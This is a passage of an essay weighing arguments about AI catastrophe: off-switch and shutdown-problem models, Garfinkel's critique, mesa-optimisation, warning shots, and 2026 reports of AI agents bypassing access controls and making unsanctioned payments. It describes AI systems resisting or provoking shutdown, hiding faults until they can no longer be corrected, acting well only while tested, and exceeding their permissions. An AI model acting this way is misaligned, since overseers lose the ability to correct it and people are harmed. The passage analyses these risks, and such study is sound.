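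The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which becomes less plausible as robots become more capable. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

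| | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse when she has version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree when she has version 2.0, where the average is +2. Since refusing yields 0, this policy averages 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same goals. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

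Nothing terrible happens in this example, because the goals are shared and the worst result of not asking is a loss of 1. But the example shows that a well-aligned system won't always leave its off switch alone, so people couldn't treat every bypass as proof of bad goals.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Another approach is to design a system that accepts shutdown even when its goals are wrong. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. It must tolerate, and preferably help, their efforts to alter it or switch it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

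Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no incentive to resist shutdown, and thought it unwise to build one that had the incentive but couldn't act on it. A designer whose toaster burns the bread, they wrote, wouldn't respond by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A year before the off-switch game, they also doubted that uncertainty about its goals would be enough to make a system accept shutdown. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and leave it to work out how. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

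The *shutdown problem*, a smaller version of the same task, is to build an agent that stops when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious solution, rewarding the agent for shutting down, can fail because the reward can be too low or too high.

Suppose, for example, that continuing to work is worth 100 to the agent, that there is an even chance of somebody pressing the button, and that interfering with the button reduces the total value by 5. If shutting down is worth 10, leaving the button alone is worth 55 on average and disabling it is worth 95. If shutting down is worth 200, leaving the button alone is worth 150 on average and getting somebody to press it is worth 195. The agent might then do harm on purpose to alarm its programmers into pressing the button.

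A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, since interfering then loses the agent 5 and gains it nothing. Carey showed that this balance is delicate. The agent might find another use for the button's hardware, and if that use is worth even slightly more than the effort of removing the button, the agent has a reason to remove it.

Thornley proved similar results for a wider class of agents, and found that patience makes the problem worse. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts isn't much use unless it is willing to give up 50 facts now to discover 101 later. Under fairly modest assumptions, it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it discovering the 101. More patient agents would give up more facts to prevent shutdown, but an impatient agent isn't very useful.

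Developers could train an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley worries that they can punish only the kinds of interference they think of, while a capable agent could build a decoy button, make threats or talk people out of pressing the real one. After training, nobody would know whether the agent had learned to avoid all interference or only the kinds it had been punished for.

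Researchers have suggested several ways to keep an AI system from resisting shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the system's goal, so that a system that escaped human control would switch itself off. They accept that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but don't think this is a serious problem.

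Thornley himself proposes training agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter life. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents trained this way collected coins on a small grid, where pressing a button could make the game longer. The agents learned to choose more or less randomly between short and long games, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad objects that they would choose just as randomly if the long game offered vastly more coins, and so would often miss out on them. He calls this kind of loss a safety tax.

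Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard as the theorems suggest. A dog that finds something disgusting on a walk may want to eat it but still drop it when its owner says so. A system might prefer to keep running and yet stop when people ask, particularly if the request is urgent. An urgent request is evidence that something terrible is about to happen, and a system with any concern for people would take that into account. Thorstad's dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me," and avoiding extinction doesn't require perfect obedience from AI either.

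Thorstad reports that some current models resist shutdown when it would interrupt a task, but that clearer instructions can greatly reduce or eliminate the resistance.

His argument is a good reason not to treat shutdown as a separate worry. We can expect a system to resist an urgent request to shut down only if it cares little about people, and anyone who predicts resistance has to argue for that first. But the classic argument already includes support for it, in the claim that good goals are hard to instil. Anyone who accepts that claim has little reason to be reassured by the off switch, since the bad goals that make a system dangerous would also make it resist.

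### Why the owners might not press the switch

Suppose engineers solve all of this, and a system stops whenever its owner tells it to. The owner still has to give the order. (Carlsmith's 2021 version of the argument treats correction, in which people notice that a system is seeking power and stop it, as something that could fail.)

Owners and developers also influence whether a system has a dependable off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that systems built to let people switch them off are likely to be less valuable, especially when they have many actions to choose from. Thornley warns that if researchers can't make an agent both useful and easy to shut down, developers may choose a useful one that isn't easy to shut down.

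The simplest reason to leave a running system on is that nothing seems wrong. The human in the off-switch game sees the proposed action and knows what it is worth, but a real owner sees mostly good work. If the system is waiting for a treacherous turn, its record will look good until the switch no longer works. The owner may also not notice harm that builds up slowly or falls on strangers.

An owner who does see a danger may still lose money by switching the system off. *Skeptic*, though doubtful about extinction, recommends a paper by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, who warn that competition could push corporations to put profits ahead of safety. Suppose a system earns its owner $10 million a day, and the engineers find a fault with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage if the system runs for one more day. The expected damage is $100 million,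 so anybody weighing everyone's interests would switch it off. But a company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 million, half of what it earns by waiting a day.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the owner's conscience and the possibility of prison. Profit can also favour using the off switch. Russell said that if one badly designed domestic robot cooked the family cat for dinner, the whole domestic robot industry would be out of business. That is a good reason to expect companies to act on faults that are obvious and that customers care about, but a much weaker one when the only evidence is an engineer's estimate of 1 in 1,000.

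Hendrycks and his colleagues also expect people to become dependent on AI systems. A hospital that starts using an AI system to run its wards can go back to the old arrangements after a month. After five years, the staff who knew those arrangements may have left, and switching the system off would certainly harm patients. The managers would want very strong evidence before doing that, often rightly. But people come to depend most on the systems that do the most, and those systems could also do the most damage.

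The system could argue for staying on. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran an experiment where a person played an AI trapped in a box and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper, over online chat, to let it out. According to *The Spectator*, the gatekeepers knew the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous and it had nothing of value to offer them, but at least two let it out. A game between people is weak evidence about how real operators would behave, but it suggests that a human in charge of the switch isn't much of a safeguard if the system is free to talk to them.

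Finally, the owner may not hold the only copy. Hendrycks and his colleagues mention that a company could accidentally leak an AI system or that criminals could steal it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot turn off the copies on other people's computers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere. An owner who shuts down one of several copies loses the income from it but removes only part of the danger, so the shutdown is harder to justify.

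### Where the objection holds

"We would turn it off" is still a good answer for weak systems under one operator's control. Soares and colleagues accept that a simple agent is easy to make stop at the press of a button. Little prevents a single operator from pressing it if they hold every copy, can see what the system is doing and can manage without it. Brooks says that anyone chased by a killer robot should just shut the door, because the robot won't be able to open it, which is probably true of the robots he has built.

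More capable systems might also be safe to switch off, if designers can make them corrigible or if Thorstad is right that even a little concern for people would make them much safer. But having an off switch doesn't show that either condition holds. Even a perfectly obedient system will keep running if its owner is making money from it and hasn't seen it do anything wrong.

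## Would a badly aligned system be worth deploying?

An off switch matters only after somebody has released a dangerous system. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that badly aligned systems would usually be released. He reasoned that a system with the wrong goals tends to do its job badly, so its developers will have a commercial reason to fix it or drop it before anyone buys it.

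Garfinkel had read the classic texts closely, and he thought AI safety deserved much more work. He set out a first version of his critique in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He made the case at greater length in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview with Howie Lempel for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interview came out in July 2020, about a year after it was recorded.

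### A superintelligence on the doorstep

In the talk, Garfinkel retold the paperclip story to show what he thought was wrong with it. A factory owner finds a superintelligent AI on his doorstep. It has a slot for a goal, so he puts in a note saying "maximize paperclip production", and the AI takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. In this version, the AI is already smarter than any living person before anyone gives it a goal.

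Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning developers usually start with a goal, or some way of giving feedback, rather than building a capable system first and giving it a goal afterwards. The system then gradually gets better at whatever the feedback rewards. The goal needn't be simple enough to write down. Nobody can state exact rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter, but systems have learned to do both. He saw no reason why machines should learn subtle things like these but fatally fail to learn human preferences.

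That last point is weaker than the rest, because a system can learn what people prefer without caring about it. But his complaint about the order of events is serious, because the doorstep story supports a particular view of the danger. On this view, one group of researchers makes AI more capable, on a schedule that safety researchers don't control, while another group tries to work out how to give an AI good goals. If the capable AI arrives before the second group has finished, the result is a catastrophe.

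Garfinkel thought there was no such deadline, because the two groups are mostly doing the same work.

### Goals and abilities take shape together

Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any goal can go with a high level of intelligence. But he rejected what he called the process orthogonality thesis, the idea that making a system capable is a separate process from giving it goals. His own view, *entanglement*, is that these are largely one process.

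His simplest example is a thermostat. The parts that let it control the temperature also make it aim at a particular temperature. Turning the dial changes that target, but no setting would make the thermostat aim at a quiet house. For that, an engineer would have to build a different device with different abilities.

Skill and aims are harder to separate in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It chose moves by looking ahead and scoring the positions it might reach, so its programmers made it a better player partly by improving how it scored them. Skill and aims are even harder to separate in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Each round of training changes what the system tends to do, and the change can often be described equally well as a new skill or a new aim.

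A reader asked Garfinkel to defend these examples in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a forum discussion that followed the interview. He replied with a deliberately loose definition, under which a system has a goal if it is sometimes useful to think of the system as trying to achieve it. He didn't expect a more exact definition to help much, just as he didn't expect a definitive list of his cat's goals.

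The reader had objected that most of the progress behind Deep Blue came from general advances in computing that were not specific to chess. Garfinkel agreed that faster hardware helps many kinds of systems, but said that each new system's goals and capabilities still develop together during training. He also conceded that a misplaced minus sign might turn Deep Blue into a program that tries to lose and does so fairly well. Carey's example of a system that ignores its shutdown command depends on this kind of error. So entanglement is a strong tendency in engineering, but it has exceptions.

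Another commenter thought that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had just released, was one of the exceptions. OpenAI had trained it on a huge amount of text, and people then found uses for it. Garfinkel replied that if GPT-3 had a goal, it was to produce text that would be unsurprising on the internet. To get a system that writes better novels than people, developers would have to change both its abilities and its goal. They would also need an alignment technique, because nobody can write a formula for the quality of a novel.

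Both were partly right. Developers need alignment techniques to turn a language model into a useful assistant, but much of the model's ability is there before that work begins. That makes language models closer to the AI on the doorstep than Garfinkel's other examples are.

The same commenter noted that entanglement could also be a problem, because developers might know exactly what goals they want but find that their methods can produce capable systems only with other goals. Garfinkel agreed but wasn't very worried, because he didn't think anyone would want to use such systems.

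### The robot that only removes dust

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a house-cleaning robot and rewards it only for reducing the number of dust particles in the house. The robot's future owners also care about their furniture and many other things that the reward leaves out. A robot that is good at removing dust and indifferent to everything else would wreck the house. It might, for example, shred the cushions because they hold dust.

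Garfinkel thought nobody would ship a badly aligned robot, because its developers would see their mistake during training. They would probably see it before the simulated robot could work a doorknob, and certainly well before it could take over the world. They would have no robot to sell until they found a better way of telling it what people want, such as training it on people's reactions to its behaviour. He thought the same would be true of an AI city planner, because any formula a programmer could write for a good city would either be obviously inadequate or soon prove to be.

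In this example, the lack of alignment delays a product and hurts nobody. Garfinkel accepted that harder alignment means more risk, other things being equal, but he pointed out that the risk of accidents could be low even if alignment were very hard. If it took fifty years to teach a robot to clean without damaging furniture, people might keep cleaning their own homes until then.

He also expected strong incentives to solve the problem, since many valuable products are impossible with hand-written rewards. If developers somehow reached superintelligence without moving beyond those rewards, he thought no sane person would have a reason to release what they had built. Rivals wouldn't need a treaty to hold back, because none of them would gain by going first. This is the situation at the bottom of Grace's table, where doom is certain and each player does better by not building.

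The example is persuasive partly because the person who buys the robot also owns the cushions. One commenter in the forum discussion doubted that most commercial AI would be like that. A company that runs a recommendation, advertising or trading system can profit from ignoring the interests of users or other investors. A fault that hurts only those people won't necessarily delay the product, and may even improve sales.

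This objection is a good one, and it greatly narrows Garfinkel's claim. Poor alignment holds back a product when the harm falls on the people who decide whether to release it, or on customers who can refuse to pay. Russell's click-maximising systems met neither condition for years, so they stayed in use. But the objection doesn't show that a company would release a system that could cause extinction, because extinction would kill its directors as well as its customers. To release such a system, the directors would still have to be unaware of the danger or not believe in it.

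### Most possible aeroplanes have open windows

Garfinkel also criticized the way the classic argument moves from possible systems to actual ones. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most of the goals an AI might have. If most of those goals would lead an AI to seize power, it seems to follow that the AI people build probably will.

Garfinkel didn't think the conclusion followed. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, he pointed out that most possible aeroplane designs have some windows open in flight. Engineers don't choose designs at random, so passengers needn't worry about this.

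He gave several versions of this point. In one, a person can leave a sheet of paper whole on a table or tear it into 100 pieces and arrange them in a row. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders for the pieces and only one way to leave the paper whole. Most possible preferences about the paper would therefore favour tearing it up, yet visitors to an office hardly ever tear up the paper they find there.

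His best version comes from machine learning. Suppose we train a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track, giving it negative feedback whenever it stops too early or too late. We then add a million more forks beyond that point, leading all over the world. Nearly every destination the train might prefer now lies past the stopping point, so instrumental convergence strongly favours carrying on. But the extra track doesn't change how hard it is to train the train to stop.

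These examples refute the simple counting argument. Garfinkel added that orthogonality and instrumental convergence are not mistaken, but he thought people had concluded too much from them, since the two claims together are nowhere near enough to establish a high level of risk.

But an aeroplane designer can see an open window and knows what it will do at 10,000 metres. AI developers mostly choose systems by their behaviour and can't see what goals the systems have. The toy train is a fairer comparison, but it reaches the stopping point repeatedly in training and gets feedback every time. No AI system gets feedback on thousands of real opportunities to take over the world. Training can rule out every goal that leads to bad behaviour in the cases it covers. But if many different goals lead to good behaviour in those cases and different behaviour elsewhere, it still matters how many of them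 are dangerous.

### How a bad system could still get out

Garfinkel conceded to Lempel and colleagues that some badly aligned systems might be released anyway. He used the term "unhappy valley" for the case where a system is aligned well enough to seem worth using but not well enough to be safe.

His example was city planning. A planner that demolished hospitals to shorten car journeys would never get past a demonstration. But suppose developers train one on residents' opinions of earlier plans. Its plans cut traffic and please voters, so more cities adopt it. It may have learned to aim for favourable opinions from residents soon after a plan is finished, which is nearly the same as aiming for good plans. The difference could stay hidden for decades while the system gained control over water, power and transport.

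The unhappy valley changes the earlier invented example, in which 900 of developers' 1,000 systems were misaligned. Suppose that 890 of the 900 fail as plainly as the dust robot and ten have faults that no test reveals. If developers shelve those 890, they release 100 sound systems and ten misaligned ones, so only about 9 per cent of released systems are misaligned. This is the kind of result Garfinkel had in mind.

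But companies don't usually shelve a product that they have spent years on. They change it until it stops damaging houses. Suppose nine out of ten of these repairs give a system the right goals, and the tenth only hides the wrong ones. All 1,000 systems are then good enough to release, and 99 of them, or about 10 per cent, are misaligned. If half of the repairs only hide the fault, 455 are misaligned. A visible failure therefore protects people only if fixing it also removes the cause. Garfinkel's argument shows that developers will work hard on the dust robot, but it doesn't show whether the finished robot will have the right goals.

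Garfinkel also granted that somebody might want a destructive system. In the forum discussion, he said that states might build something like the paperclip maximiser as a doomsday machine to deter their enemies. Or the ability to build one might spread until it reached a group that wanted to destroy humanity.

He thought both unlikely. A doomsday machine would be more likely than nuclear weapons to kill its owner, who might struggle to convince anybody that it worked without using it. Apocalyptic groups are rare, the first such systems would probably take enormous resources to build, and governments would have unusually strong reasons to keep those resources from such groups. These reasons are sensible, but the one about resources depends on how long powerful systems stay expensive.

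He also allowed for failures of robustness, in which a system behaves well in the conditions it was trained in but badly in others. The tank-spotting network failed this way when the weather stopped matching the answers. One forum commenter asked whether an AI that had become the most powerful agent on earth wouldn't be in conditions unlike any its developers could provide in training. Another pointed out that when machine learning systems fail, they often do so in ways a human never would. Even a company that could test a cleaning robot in a thousand houses couldn't test how a system behaves with the power to disobey everyone.

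### When training rewards the right thing

The strongest reply to Garfinkel is that a system might do excellent work and still have the wrong goal. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described how this could happen in their 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

An optimiser is anything that searches through possibilities for one that scores well on some measure. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for settings of a model that earn a high reward. The model it finds could be an optimiser too, making plans and picking whichever best serves a goal of its own. Hubinger and his colleagues called such a model a *mesa-optimiser*. Training selects a model for its behaviour, so a mesa-optimiser's goal can differ from the one the developers were rewarding, as long as it produces well-rewarded behaviour during training.

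A commenter in the forum discussion compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up wanting other things too, and many now use contraception.

To see why this matters for Garfinkel's argument, suppose the cleaning company has learned from the dust robot and now has people inspect and rate each house after the robot finishes. One robot might learn to aim for a clean, undamaged house, and another might learn to aim for high ratings. In every training house where the inspectors notice everything, the two robots do the same thing and earn the same rewards, so the company would be equally happy to sell either. They behave differently only when the second robot can get a good rating without earning it, perhaps by hiding a broken vase. A much more capable robot could do worse by finding a way to control the people who give the ratings.

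Nobody would sell the dust robot because its bad goal spoiled its work, but the robot that wants ratings does its work well. If it also understands that its developers would retrain it for hiding vases, it has a reason not to hide any until they can no longer stop it. This is the treacherous turn again, except that the bad goal now comes from ordinary training rather than from a foolish instruction.

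Garfinkel had doubts about this reply. He told Lempel and colleagues that nobody had yet argued for it in enough detail, which was fair, since the paper came out the same year they recorded the interview. He also suggested that a system might learn the wrong goal because it was too simple to represent the right one, in which case more training might correct the goal. For example, a crude robot might treat the smell of polish as cleanliness, and a better one would learn the difference.

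More training would work if it included houses that smelled of polish but were still dirty. If nothing in training distinguishes the two goals, the system makes no errors for more training to correct. In 2020, nobody could say how often systems would develop goals of their own. One participant in the forum discussion called mesa-optimisation the best current case for AI risk, but wished somebody would make the case crisper.

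In the same discussion, Garfinkel said that people would destroy themselves by accident only if training methods that looked promising produced murderous systems and nobody could notice anything seriously wrong with the methods until such a system existed. He doubted both conditions. He thought a method based on learning human preferences would have to be really terrible to end in mass murder, though he admitted that mesa-optimisation might count against this intuition. He also expected gradual progress to give developers plenty of warning.

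In one exchange about these doubts, a commenter imagined a vastly more powerful version of the system that chooses what people see on Facebook. It learns that depressed users spend more time on the site, so it makes users depressed except when engineers might notice. Garfinkel answered that a system rewarded for the length of a browsing session would have no long-term aims to scheme for, and that it would have to try a great many strange and unrewarding behaviours before it found a way to manipulate the wider world.

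The commenter replied that Facebook wouldn't want a system that optimized only for the current session. Such a system might show somebody a troll's post and keep him arguing for hours, after which he avoids Facebook for months. The company would do better to reward the system for results over a longer period. This seems right, and it is a problem for Garfinkel's argument, because the commercial pressure that leads to the dust robot being fixed would here push a company towards systems that plan further ahead. The commenter also thought nobody could be very confident about whether a system would do something alarming before it was capable enough to hide it.

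### Did he criticise the right argument?

Some defenders of the classic argument thought Garfinkel had misread it. The presenter of the AISafety.com Reading Group recorded 80 minutes of video in reply to the interview. He argued that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the speed of AI progress. He also thought an interview was a poor format for criticising texts, because the speaker can't choose every qualification carefully and gives few exact references. When Lempel pointed him to written versions of the case, the presenter said he might have dismissed them too early.

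He had a point about the texts. The AI with a slot for its goal is a caricature of Yudkowsky's position, at least as he put it in 2006. Yudkowsky's tank-spotting network and smile-making machine both learned their tasks from examples, and the researchers in Bostrom's story release a system that has passed every test. The system looks useful in each of these stories, so Garfinkel's argument about useless systems doesn't apply.

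But Garfinkel was also criticising a view many readers had taken from those texts, that alignment is a separate task with a deadline and that disaster is the default because most possible goals are bad. The commenter who had raised the deadline in the forum discussion accepted that capability and alignment develop together, but didn't think this affected the classic argument much. In his view, the idea had always been that a system would seem aligned throughout its training and turn out not to be once it was extremely powerful. If so, the argument depends on hidden faults, and its supporters have to show that such faults are likely, not just that a paperclip maximiser is possible or that alignment is hard.

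### Training on human feedback

By the time Hear This Idea interviewed Garfinkel in 2023, he was running the Centre for the Governance of AI, and part of his forecast had come true. Chatbot developers had moved beyond hand-written rewards. They asked people to rate a model's answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, then used the ratings to train it. As he had expected, they did this largely because it made better products.

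He still placed little weight on the classic arguments. Most of his attention had moved to what a system learns when people consistently penalise it for violence and deception, which the dust robot example can't settle. The system might come to dislike violence, or it might learn to avoid violence only when somebody could stop it or punish it afterwards.

Garfinkel thought other researchers dismissed the hopeful answer too quickly, and he used evolution to support it. Evolution selected against setting fire to yourself and your family, and people today avoid it because they don't want to do it, without calculating the effect on their genes. Evolution did not consistently select against violence, because killing rivals sometimes helped people pass on their genes. Yet most people have a strong aversion to killing, even in situations their ancestors never met. Some drone operators, for example,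 develop post-traumatic stress, and hardly anyone would kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for ten dollars, even if nobody would find out. Developers can penalise violence far more consistently than evolution did, so AI systems might end up with a stronger aversion to it than people have.

The same history also worried Garfinkel. Some people do kill, and some seem to have no aversion to it. People have also acquired goals that nobody could have predicted from what evolution rewarded. His example was the members of his own movement who care about the welfare of digital minds in other galaxies billions of years from now. If training gives AI systems similarly unpredictable goals, some of those goals could be dangerous, and developers understand too little about how the systems work to find out in advance. He said he would find it strange to be very calm about this, and his estimate of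 the chance of catastrophe was higher than it had been in 2020.

The evolutionary argument gives some reason to expect training to produce real aversions, but it is less reassuring when one system can do enormous damage. A society can survive a few people who lack the usual aversion to killing, because each has about as much power as anybody else.

Garfinkel's original argument still works well against plainly useless systems, since anyone who predicts that a company will release something like the dust robot has to explain why it would want to. The argument works much less well against a system that is useful, profitable and slightly wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. Garfinkel found it hard to imagine an American company releasing a product that it gave a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but he could imagine people at a company dismissing a quarter of a per cent chance that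 a security flaw would cause a really substantial catastrophe. They could face that decision over a system that customers were already waiting for, but not over the dust robot, because nobody would buy one.

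## Would people notice the problem and fix it in time?

Garfinkel's argument doesn't cover a useful system whose fault nobody notices before its release. Optimists expect people to notice and fix such a fault after release, while the harm it can do is still limited. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, defended this view in an August 2019 interview, which AI Impacts published that year as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*.

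Shah's case depends on *warning shots*, which are visible but limited failures that reveal a safety problem before it can cause a catastrophe. He expected AI systems to produce them and researchers to learn from them, because extinction would be as bad for the people who build AI as for everyone else.

### A 90 per cent chance, with conditions

Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI progress to be gradual. If AI systems improve step by step, their first failures will probably be ones that people survive. By "gradual" he meant that systems would go from twice as capable as a human to three times and then four, though these steps might follow one another quickly. He was ruling out a jump in which the best system is twice as capable as a human for a few months and then somebody deploys one that is 10,000 times as capable.

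Rohin Shah estimated a roughly 90 per cent chance that advanced AI won't cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of its own goals, even without further help from longtermists, people who give priority to humanity's long-run future. He imagined that the AI safety field vanished but that its past work remained, along with the conscientious researchers in the rest of AI. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) describes the figure more broadly, as the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention, but the estimate doesn't cover other ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. It was Shah's own view before he adjusted for the opinions of researchers who disagreed, and he said that 90 per cent felt much too confident.

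If a system instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he thought the chance of doom was about 70 per cent, maybe more, though he trusted this figure even less than the first.

Shah's optimism depends heavily on his expectation that progress will be gradual. If the total risk is 10 per cent and the risk after a jump is 70 per cent, he can have given a jump at most about a one-in-seven chance. Suppose he gave it one in ten. The jump would then account for 7 of his 10 percentage points, and the risk if progress is gradual would be only about 3 per cent. Someone who gave a jump a 50 per cent chance but otherwise agreed with him would put the total risk at about 37 per cent. Much of the disagreement between Shah and Yudkowsky could therefore come from their different expectations about the speed of progress, even if they agreed about how researchers behave.

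### The argument step by step

Shah's argument, with some help from Garfinkel, has four premises:

1. AI capability rises gradually.
2. Small failures come before large ones.
3. People recognise the small failures for what they are.
4. People respond with fixes that remove the cause, and do so before a system with the same fault can cause a catastrophe.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Even if capability rose smoothly, there could still be a treacherous turn, in which case the first visible failure would be the catastrophe itself. Shah agreed that if AI did cause extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved, because people would turn off a system that ignored them. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people in a less damaging case. Garfinkel argued similarly in his 80,000 Hours interview that weak systems would make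 clumsy attempts at deception, and that developers would see these fail long before any system could deceive them well enough to cause a catastrophe. Shah later compared weak systems to children, who deceive people in ways that adults can detect.

This is a good argument against a treacherous turn that comes without warning. It assumes that some systems will try to deceive people before being able to judge whether they will succeed, as a child tells unconvincing lies because he doesn't know that they are unconvincing. A system that understood its developers' monitoring well might skip that stage and wait until it could succeed. But the argument doesn't need every system to make this mistake. With many systems from several developers, one obvious attempt might be enough to alert everybody, provided that people interpreted it correctly.

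Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked Shah whether developers might blame a failed deception on unfamiliar conditions and then release a bigger version of the same system. Shah found it strange to think that people would notice a system withholding information and not investigate, but he admitted he had no particular argument that it couldn't happen.

He also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they became more capable, because they would start to use the concepts that people use, such as objects, causes and deception. Researchers could already generate the picture that most strongly activated a single artificial neuron in an image-recognition network, which gave them some idea of what the neuron detected. Shah hoped that similar methods would one day find the part of a network that responds when one person is trying to deceive another. He called this mostly intuition.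 If it is right, people could catch deception by looking inside a system, without waiting for it to make a mistake.

Shah granted that one kind of catastrophe would involve no deception. People might hand over one job after another to AI systems that do each job better, until the systems run the whole economy and people have little say in it. There may never be a failure to notice, because every system does what its owner bought it to do.

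The last premise was the one Shah expected people to dispute. Pessimists thought researchers would fix a problem only superficially, redeploy the system and hope for the best. As evidence against this, Shah pointed to the large amount of research on fairness that followed once somebody noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using their systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because he believed the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

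The example shows that researchers respond to a problem once they know about it. But the systems stayed in use while the problem remained unsolved, which is tolerable for unfairness but would not be for a fault that could kill everybody. Shah answered that people would respond in proportion to the danger. In an online discussion of the interview, he asked whether anyone would ignore extremely compelling evidence that every AI system above a certain size would kill us all. Hardly anyone would, but real warnings may be much less compelling, and a limited failure doesn't usually prove what a more capable system would do.

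### Carlsmith's three replies

Carlsmith took warning shots seriously in his 2021 report, but he gave three reasons not to rely on them.

People may recognise a problem without solving it. Engineers under pressure may stop the bad behaviour without learning what caused it, and the fault may then return in a form that is harder to see.

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether a failed fix hides a fault. Suppose five generations of AI systems share a fault before the sixth is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In each generation, developers have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the fault, and half of their fixes remove it. If a failed fix does no harm, they have a 40 per cent chance of success in each generation, and the chance that the fault survives all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If a failed fix hides the fault for good, developers get only one attempt, and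 the fault survives about half the time, even though warnings are just as frequent and developers are just as good at noticing them.

A participant in the same online discussion thought that machine learning had a culture of trying random fixes until something seemed to work. His example was a family of image generators whose pictures were very convincing but left out entire classes of image. Researchers knew about the fault and worked on it, but in his view they mostly patched it while the pictures kept getting better. Shah replied that people may have wanted good pictures more than complete coverage. He agreed that researchers often settle for such patches, but thought they do so only where the results don't immediately matter, and he asked for cases where a patch had caused real harm. That was a reasonable request in 2020, when most AI systems could do little harm outside a laboratory.

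Carlsmith also argued that more capable systems would give fewer visible warnings. Garfinkel and Shah expected clumsy attempts at deception, but those would come from weaker systems. More capable ones would be better at telling when somebody was watching and what they could get away with. A fall in the number of incidents could therefore mean either that the fixes had worked or that the systems had become better at hiding. This uncertainty would be greatest when a mistake could do the most damage.

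Carlsmith's remaining reply was that some people would go ahead in spite of the warnings, just as governments and companies have kept burning fossil fuels after decades of evidence about climate change. The comparison is imperfect, because an oil company's directors can expect other people to suffer most of the damage, while nobody could escape extinction. Carlsmith still expected more from society's response than Nate Soares did.

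In the discussion with Shah, one commenter made the point about careless developers more strongly. He thought that one group that didn't understand the danger would be enough, and that a ban would be hard to enforce because laws differ between countries and the main thing a developer needs is access to a computer. He also didn't expect new evidence to persuade people who had ignored the old evidence, just as one more transitional fossil wouldn't convince a creationist.

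Another participant objected that this assumed a sudden jump in capability, and Shah agreed that the reasoning fitted that case better. If progress is gradual, a lone group in a basement is not the main worry, because other AI systems could police a rogue one, as LeCun expected. But the danger remains if some of the leading developers are careless, or if careful developers all trust the same inadequate fix.

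The commenter also said, in a remark that has held up well, that testing hundreds of things in a laboratory until one works is fine as long as the systems aren't smart enough to break out, or to realise that they are being tested and behave well until release.

### The warnings of 2026

Shah had told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he learned more about how AI researchers deal with problems in practice. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came in the summer of 2026, and more disclosures followed in the autumn. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. In one, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent made a payment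 from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

Anthropic reported similar incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data, with minimal effects on the world.

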